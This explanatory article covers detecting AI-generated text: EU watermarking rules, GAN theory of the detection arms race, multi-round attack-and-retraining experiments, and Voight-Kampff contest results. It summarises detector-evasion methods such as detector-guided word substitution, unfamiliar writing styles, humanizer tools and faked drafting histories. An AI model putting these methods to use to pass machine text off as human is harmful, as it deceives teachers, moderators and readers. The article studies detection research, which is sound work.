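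This duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

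The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) details who must be able to query a detector, which Article 50(2) doesn't specify. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance, and providers that don't sign have to show that their own measures are adequate. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the section on providers.

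Signatories to the code must offer a free detector for their own marks. If the general public may see the content, they must normally be able to use the detector too. For watermarks in plain text, however, signatories may limit access to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. According to the code, these tests are less reliable and may mislead people. Signatories must lift the restriction once better methods become standard.

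To protect detectors from attack, the code also encourages rate limits and requires signatories to secure access where uncontrolled use could compromise the marks. However, schools, newsrooms, researchers and several other groups must get free access with unlimited requests. For these groups, the defence against repeated tries depends on how carefully providers check who is asking. The exception for text could help the teacher, since her school may qualify for access that a student at home would not get.

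Images and other files are easier to check in public because they can carry signed metadata, a record of origin with a digital signature. Anyone can verify the signature without the secret key that created it, so even unlimited checks don't help an attacker forge one. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* is a public tool of this kind that runs in the user's browser. The metadata can get lost when someone copies or converts a file, which is one reason the code usually requires a watermark as well. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it has only the watermark, and the code exempts very short texts from that requirement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) gives the threshold as 200 tokens, about 150 words.

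The code doesn't require signatories to offer detectors that work without a mark, such as REACT and Pangram. Its drafters concluded in June 2026 that such methods were not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. Signatories that offer such a detector anyway may restrict it to verified experts.

The public has better access to detectors for images and audio than for text. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool that checks images and audio. OpenAI announced in October that it would extend its marking to text in the EU. Anthropic offers its text detector only to eligible organisations and some business customers (*How Claude marks AI-generated content*). *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Scott Aaronson, who was "gratified"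 that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still lacked effective detection tools.

The code also requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, to reduce the need to query many separate detectors. They can use a common query method, a shared detector, a readable marker in the content that shows which detector to use, or another equally effective solution.

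## Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

After a defender retrains a detector in response to an attack, the next attacker can adapt to the new version. Duan and colleagues built REACT by running this exchange within a single training run. Outside the laboratory, it continues for as long as anyone wants machine-generated text to pass as human. A well-known theorem describes where the exchange would end under ideal conditions.

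### The end point in theory

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator by making it compete with a detector. They compare the generator to counterfeiters and the detector to the police, who push each other to improve until nobody can tell the fake money from the real. Researchers call such a system a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

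The detector gives each item x a probability D(x) that it is genuine. With H for the distribution of genuine items and M for the generator's, the two sides compete over

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim H}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim M}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

V is high when genuine items get high probabilities and fakes get low ones, so the detector tries to raise it and the generator tries to lower it. Against any fixed generator, the best detector is

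$$D^*(x) = \frac{H(x)}{H(x) + M(x)}$$

Suppose 3% of genuine essays open with a personal anecdote, but only 1% of machine essays do. A detector with no other information should give an essay with such an opening a 0.03/0.04, or 0.75, probability of being genuine. The generator's essays then become harder to detect as more of them open with anecdotes, until their share also reaches 3% and the probability falls to 0.5.

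The same happens with every other difference. If the detector always uses its best reply, the value of the game becomes

$$V = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(H, M)$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance that is zero only when two distributions are identical. The generator therefore does best when it matches the genuine distribution exactly. The detector then gives every item a probability of one half, which is guessing.

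In his later research agenda, Goodfellow applied this result to detectors of fake media. He argued that, given enough computation and data, the contest ends with fakes that come from the same distribution as real media. Detectors can do better than chance only until then.

### Where the conditions fail

The theorem shows that this end point exists. Goodfellow and colleagues need further assumptions to show that training reaches it. The detector and the generator must both have enough capacity to represent whatever function they need. Before each change to the generator, the detector must do as well as it can against the current generator, and the generator must improve in small enough steps. V also averages over the true distributions, which amounts to having unlimited data.

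Real networks don't meet these conditions. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a survey of the theory, points out that nobody knows how much capacity is enough or can train a detector to its optimum in every round, and that the proof doesn't guarantee that training will finish in any finite number of rounds. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their guarantee doesn't cover real networks and relied instead on the networks' good results in practice.

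A shortage of data changes the end point. If the detector has only the teacher's 32 genuine essays, the average over H becomes an average over those 32, and the generator that minimises V reproduces them, which the teacher would recognise at once as copies.

A GAN's generator never receives a genuine item during training. It learns about the genuine source only from the detector, whose internals show how a small change to an item would alter its score. In the authentication game of Mor and colleagues, the attacker's shortage of genuine samples protected the detector. That protection is missing in a GAN because the generator can extract whatever the detector has learned. A student who can't see the output of the teacher's program can't use it this way.

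The generator in a GAN may also produce any output, whereas most attackers need to convey something specific, such as a propagandist's false claim. If genuine news reports almost never contain that claim, no generator can put it in every report and still match the genuine distribution. A detector that looked only at style might miss the difference, but a fact-checker wouldn't. This constraint on attackers helps the teacher less, because the whole class is answering the same question and many genuine essays contain the content her student needs.

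Finally, D depends only on the item itself. Goodfellow notes that detectors could do better with other signals, and that cryptographic signatures on real media may prove more useful than detectors of fakes. Even if a generator's images looked exactly like real photographs, they would lack the camera's signature. A teacher who has seen three drafts of an essay also has evidence that the final text doesn't contain.

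For these reasons the end point is a poor forecast, but that doesn't make detectors safe, because an attacker can win without reaching it. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a generator trained for too long against an unchanged detector can collapse onto a few outputs. They count this as a failure because they want variety, but a student who needs only one essay doesn't need variety and can succeed against a detector that is still far better than chance on average.

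### Ten rounds against one attack

*Humanizing Machine-Generated Content* (Zhou, He and Sun, 2024) reports an early experiment with many rounds of attack and retraining. The data were news, essays and research texts averaging about 137 words, and the detector was trained on 720,000 of them. The attacker used the detector's internals to choose which words to replace in machine-generated texts, and the replacements had to pass automatic checks on grammar and meaning.

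Zhou and colleagues divided 90,000 further texts into ten parts, one for each round. In each round, they attacked the latest version of the detector, set aside 20% of the results as a test, and continued training the detector on the other 80%.

| Round | Machine texts caught after the attack | Attack success rate | Human texts flagged (estimate) | Seconds per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 2% | 9 |
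| 2 | 1.7% | 98.3% | 8% | 15 |
| 3 | 4.8% | 95.2% | 8% | 21 |
| 4 | 32.6% | 67.4% | 7% | 26 |
| 5 | 58.9% | 40.8% | 7% | 30 |
| 6 | 78.3% | 21.3% | 12% | 32 |
| 7 | 87.1% | 12.5% | 10% | 33 |
| 8 | 90.2% | 9.5% | 10% | 33 |
| 9 | 87.3% | 12.2% | 6% | 33 |
| 10 | 85.1% | 14.9% | 11% | 32 |

The first rounds of retraining barely improved the detector, which needed more than 20,000 new examples before it caught even a third of the attacked texts. It then improved quickly and levelled off after about seven rounds and 50,000 examples. The attack's success rate rose again in the last two rounds, so the detector's performance may not have fully stabilized.

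Retraining also made attacks take more computing time. In the first round, the attacker spent about nine seconds of computing for each text that got through. From the seventh round on, each attempt took more than three times as long and usually failed, so each success took between three and a half and six minutes. That would slow down someone who wants to post thousands of texts but would hardly bother a student, although an essay that fails once may fail again however long the student waits.

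The shares of human texts flagged are estimates calculated from the paper's AUROC and true-positive rate (TPR). Zhou and colleagues seem to have calculated AUROC from the detector's verdicts instead of its scores. AUROC would then be the average of the shares of human and machine texts classified correctly, which exactly fits their results on a second dataset, and the false-positive rate would be 1 + TPR − 2 × AUROC. That rate rose from about 2% in the first round to about 10% in most of the later ones, so some of the added robustness came from flagging more text of every kind. A 10% false-positive rate is too high for checking students' work.

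Zhou and colleagues judged the final detector impractical because it still missed more than 10% of attacked texts. Even that result depends on the attacker using the same method in all ten rounds. A detector trained on 50,000 examples of one kind of attack should become good at recognising it, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would detect another kind.

### The Voight-Kampff contest

The annual Voight-Kampff contest gives some idea of what happens when inventive attackers change their method. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes its "builder–breaker" format, in which some teams submit detectors and others submit machine-generated texts designed to defeat them.

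Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, compare the best fool rate (the share of machine texts that the detectors classified as human) in the 2024 and 2025 contests. It rose from 0.049 to 0.654, which they attribute to better attacks, since the same generators were available in both years.

Part of the jump came from a harder task. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, explain that detectors in the first year received two texts, one human and one machine-written, and had to pick out the human one. In 2025 they received a single text. Suppose a detector rates the human text 0.2 on a scale of machine-likeness and the machine text 0.4. It gets the pair right, but with a threshold of 0.5 it misses the machine text when given only that text.

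The 2025 figure is also an average over all the detectors entered, many of them weak. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) report it as 0.63, after correcting a scoring error, in that year's *Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*. Only eight of the 24 detectors matched or beat a simple word-frequency baseline. The winner was much better than average, missing 1.8% of machine texts over the whole test and flagging 0.6% of human ones. It also did well on the texts the attacking teams submitted.

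### Retraining on last year's attacks

Galat and Rizoiu entered the 2026 contest as attackers, but they first trained a detector. They had four generators write 1,320 texts, some of them with the methods that had done best in 2025. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a bigger version of the encoder in REACT, on these texts and on human texts from the contest.

An ordinary detector misclassified between 57% and 99% of the texts from the winning 2025 attack as human, depending on the generator. The retrained detector misclassified at most 2.5% of them, and it flagged no more than 4% of human texts from the contest's collection. A published attack can therefore lose most of its effectiveness after one round of retraining, with far fewer examples than Zhou and colleagues used.

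Galat and Rizoiu report that the 2025 attack fooled the retrained detector less often than plain machine text did, by 50 to 74 percentage points. Taken at face value, those differences imply that the detector missed between 51% and 77% of the same generators' plain text. If so, retraining helped against the attack but left a larger weakness against plain machine text, and a student could often have evaded detection by handing in the chatbot's first answer. Galat and Rizoiu present the difference only as evidence that the old attack had become self-defeating.

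They then tried machine text in a style very different from anything in the detector's training data, using a version of the detector they had designed as a harder test. The table shows the results beside the earlier ones.

| Machine text | Detector | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack of 2024 | Contest detectors, choosing between two texts | 0.049 |
| Best attack of 2025 | Contest detectors, judging one text | 0.654 |
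| Best attack of 2025 | Retrained on such attacks | 0.025 or less |
| Unfamiliar style | Retrained on the 2025 attacks | 0.798 |
| Unfamiliar style | Retrained again, with human writing in that style | 0.846 |
| Imitation of the detector's own human examples | Both retrained versions | 0.006 or less |
| Unfamiliar style | Three detectors trained only on contest data | 0.19 on average |

The fifth row shows the result of an obvious remedy. Galat and Rizoiu added about 1,000 human passages in the unfamiliar style to the training data and predicted that the fool rate would fall to 0.20 or less. Instead, it rose slightly to 0.846. A rise this small means little with only 20 topics, but the prediction clearly failed.

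Galat and Rizoiu suggest that the new passages taught the detector to accept the style as human but not to recognise machine text written in it. The best detector in the GAN formula needs both H(x) and M(x), but the remedy added data only about H. Against the 2025 attacks, by contrast, the detector had trained on the attackers' own output. Nobody has yet reported an experiment that also adds machine text in the unfamiliar style. There is some reason to expect that this would help, because Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors recovered from near-total failure once they trained on the new model's rewrites.

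The sixth row goes against the GAN theory, in which the attacker wins by moving closer to the genuine source. Galat and Rizoiu gave the generator human examples from the detector's own training data to imitate, and predicted a fool rate of at least 0.85, but the detector caught almost every text. It had plenty of data in the region around those examples and could distinguish the imitations from the originals. The successful attack moved away from the detector's data, to a region where its verdicts were unreliable.

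Text that is unfamiliar to a general detector is usually also unlike what the teacher's students write, so an essay in such a style might pass the detector and still surprise her. A moderator who sees posts from millions of strangers doesn't know how each of them usually writes.

### What one detector misses

The three detectors in the last row had trained on data from the 2025 contest, without Galat and Rizoiu's generated texts. They caught about four-fifths of the texts that had fooled the retrained detector. Conversely, one style fooled the three detectors 93% of the time and never fooled the retrained one. Most of the attacks that worked against one kind of detector failed against the other, so an attacker who didn't know which kind was in use would have had to guess which attack would work.

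Galat and Rizoiu found one exception, a second unfamiliar style that fooled the retrained detector in 65% of 300 texts and the other three detectors in at least 97%. But on one topic, which called for an argumentative essay, the retrained detector caught all 14 texts. They think the structure of the argument was still recognizable. School essays usually have to argue something too, but one topic is weak evidence that this would keep a teacher from being fooled.

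These tests of unfamiliar styles all used 20 topics and one generator, Claude Opus 4.7. Galat and Rizoiu built the retrained detectors themselves, on a much smaller model than the winner of the 2025 contest used. Their fool rate of about 0.8 shows that retraining can leave a large gap, but such text might fool the best available detector at a different rate.

The live contest gave a somewhat different ranking. Galat and Rizoiu's team took the first five places among the attackers. The detectors' average score was 0.144 on the team's best entry and 0.926 on the entry in tenth place. An entry named after the winning 2025 attack came third, at 0.197. The attack that had reached 0.846 in the laboratory appears to have come ninth, at 0.499. So the attack that retraining had almost eliminated in the laboratory was still one of the most effective against the contest's detectors a year later.

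Some builders try to avoid depending on the last attack. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a detector for the 2026 contest that uses 44 general measures of a text, such as the richness of its vocabulary. In a related task, its builders had found that clues tied to particular generators worked very well on the training data but never appeared in texts on new subjects, where vocabulary and compression measures still gave usable values. They accepted a weaker signal on familiar text because it was less likely to disappear.

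### Who pays for each round

To retrain the detector, the defender needs examples of the new attack and current human writing, and has to retest the false-positive rate before anyone relies on the new version. A company can do this work for thousands of schools at once. The teacher would have to do it alone, and her 32 genuine essays are too few to tell whether the new version wrongly flags more honest students than the old one did.

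Evading a detector may lower the quality of an attacker's text. In the 2025 contest, one paraphrasing program got 42% of its texts past the winning detector, which no other disguise in the organisers' tests affected. But Bevendorff and colleagues warn that the program's output sometimes degenerated into strings of punctuation or seemingly random fragments.

The newer attack, which used an unfamiliar style, was both harder to catch than the winning attack of 2025 and less damaging to the text. Galat and Rizoiu had language models judge how likely each text was to be human. Plain machine text averaged 0.54, the 2025 winner 0.30, and machine text in the first unfamiliar style 0.535, while human passages in that style averaged 0.76. These scores came from models rather than people, and they measured how natural the text seemed, not whether it did what its author wanted.

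Having to preserve meaning may also hinder the attacker less than a defender would hope. In a separate test by Zhou and colleagues, in which the attacker couldn't see inside the detector, 46.4% of attacks succeeded with a check on meaning and 47.6% without it. But the check was an automatic similarity score, which is lenient, and a reader who cared about the argument might have rejected some of the texts that passed.

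Repeated rounds of attack and retraining also harm a third group, honest authors who never chose to take part. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested detectors on human abstracts that a model had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. After a commercial rewriting tool had processed the machine-edited and machine-written abstracts, both detectors flagged fewer than 4%. The paper concludes that an honest author who has a chatbot polish the language runs a higher risk of punishment than a cheat who pays for a rewriting tool.

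In a school that allows such help, a detector that has become stricter in response to cheating will mostly flag students who broke no rules.

Some companies earn money both from detecting machine-generated text and from helping people produce it. Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, summarises a New York Times investigation which found that Grammarly offers teachers a tool to check how a document was written and students one that rewrites text to sound human. The detector GPTZero can also write a complete paper. Jenny Maxwell, who runs education at Grammarly's parent company, summed up the race between the two kinds of tool as "Bigger cat, bigger mouse" and called it "ultimately, a dead end."

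### When human writing moves

So far we have treated the genuine distribution H as fixed while attackers and detectors adapt. But people read machine text every day, which can make their own writing more like it. Some people also now worry about being mistaken for a machine, which can make them write less like one.

Writers who fear a false accusation may avoid whatever they think detectors look for. Their fear has some basis. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, recent abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher scores from both detectors. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. To be safe, theologians might have to give up words their field has used for generations, even if they have no part in the contest between attackers and detectors.

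There is little direct evidence on how many people change their writing style to look less like a machine, or whether it works. The 2025 contest included 72 texts by people who had hidden their personal style, and detectors still recognised most of the texts as human. This suggests that changing one's style doesn't by itself cause a text to be flagged. But those volunteers wrote before modern chatbots existed, and they were trying to hide their identity, not to look less like a machine.

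Other evidence suggests a shift towards machine style. TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* (2026) reports an analysis of 18,989 research abstracts from 2019 to 2026, which counted words often associated with chatbots. After late 2022, their frequency in computational linguistics rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 words. For 200-word abstracts, that is a rise from one such word in every 26 abstracts to one in every three or four. The frequency rose from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience, but only from 0.9 to 1.3 in mathematics.

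The analysis comes from Fırat Mıhcı, who founded a company that makes machine text sound human and so has a stake in the conclusion that detectors are unreliable. Word counts also don't show whether researchers have picked up a chatbot's vocabulary or let a chatbot write the sentence. The same doubt applies to the abstracts that Pangram and GPTZero scored. Both detectors flagged none of the abstracts from before ChatGPT but 9 to 15% of the recent ones.

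Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of genuine texts and 5% of machine texts, and both kinds of text are equally common. By the formula for the best detector, a text with that phrase has a 1/6 probability of being genuine. If people adopt the phrase and it comes to appear in 4% of genuine texts, the probability rises to 4/9. A detector that nobody has retrained still uses 1/6, so it will underestimate the probability that a text with the phrase is genuine.

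Retraining on recent human writing would correct this, but such writing is getting harder to identify. Researchers can be sure that a person wrote a text from 2015, but not one from 2025. If undisclosed machine text enters the human half of the training data, the detector learns to classify it as human, which Mıhcı describes as a loop.

Words that are typical of machine-generated text can also fall out of use. "Delve", which many people associate with chatbots, appeared in 2.75% of the abstracts from 2024 but only 0.12% of those collected so far for 2026, so a detector that relied on it would have been useful for about two years. Authors may have learned to remove the word, or newer models may use it less.

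The teacher is better placed than most to collect recent essays that are certainly human, because she can have her students write in class without a computer. Each set takes an hour of lesson time, and she would need a new one every year.

### Positions on who wins

The case for the defenders rests on limited access to the detector and on shared data. An attacker who can't query the detector has to guess which kind it is, and Galat and Rizoiu's results show how often that guess would be wrong. Most cheats also buy a tool that thousands of others use instead of inventing their own methods, so one round of retraining can affect all of the tool's customers. Galat and Rizoiu have published their detectors and attack material so that builders can train against them.

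Combining detectors would also help. A text in the first unfamiliar style would have to get past the retrained detector and three others, the best of which missed 11% of such texts. Against the second unfamiliar style, the same combination might have missed up to 65%. Each added detector can also wrongly flag more human-written texts.

The opposing view is that the attacker moves last, because a detector has to be finished before it is used, and an attacker can then look for whatever its training data didn't cover. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, doubt that any editor or technology can keep telling human from machine writing, and expect that defensive AI "will never achieve supremacy." Unfamiliar styles have repeatedly evaded detectors, which supports their view, although their essay is about institutions and doesn't measure any detector's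 performance.

Defenders can sometimes recheck old content with a newer detector, however. A school can keep the essays it receives and check them again next year with a detector trained on this year's attacks. A student who hands in a disguised essay therefore has to evade future detectors as well as the current one. Rechecking doesn't help against a fake image that spreads within hours. The school would also have to be willing to reopen old grades because of a detector's result, and every new check risks another false accusation.

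Relying on human readers instead doesn't look promising. *TURING* (2026), a study of how well people identify machine text, found that practice improved their accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2%. Two automatic detectors reached 88% on the same kind of text, clearly better than people.

Schneier and Sanders conclude instead that institutions should stop depending on the text alone. Their example is *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that closed to submissions in 2023 because so many were machine-generated. It later reopened and said it had an adequate way to tell them from human work, but nobody knows how long it will work. They argue that a magazine that wants only human work will have to limit submissions to authors it trusts. Others could accept machine-assisted work if authors disclose it. They see no harm in a job applicant polishing a CV with a chatbot, since wealthy people have always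 been able to pay for such help. They do object when someone uses a model to lie about experience or to pass off one lobbyist's letters as the views of many citizens.

This solves the magazine's problem but disadvantages unknown writers, who have had no chance to earn anyone's trust. A state school can't choose its authors, but it can ask for other evidence. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* recommends that schools pair any flag with a student's drafting history and a human judgement of the work. But Constantin reports that companies now sell students programs that fake the record of a writing session, so a school that relies on drafting histories may face a second cycle of attack and defence.

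Constantin thinks schools should reconsider what they measure, because they made the grade the goal and a chatbot is an efficient way to get one. Assessing students on work they do in front of a teacher would remove most of the opportunity to cheat, however well detectors work. But it would also take time away from teaching and leave out long essays, which students can't write in an hour.
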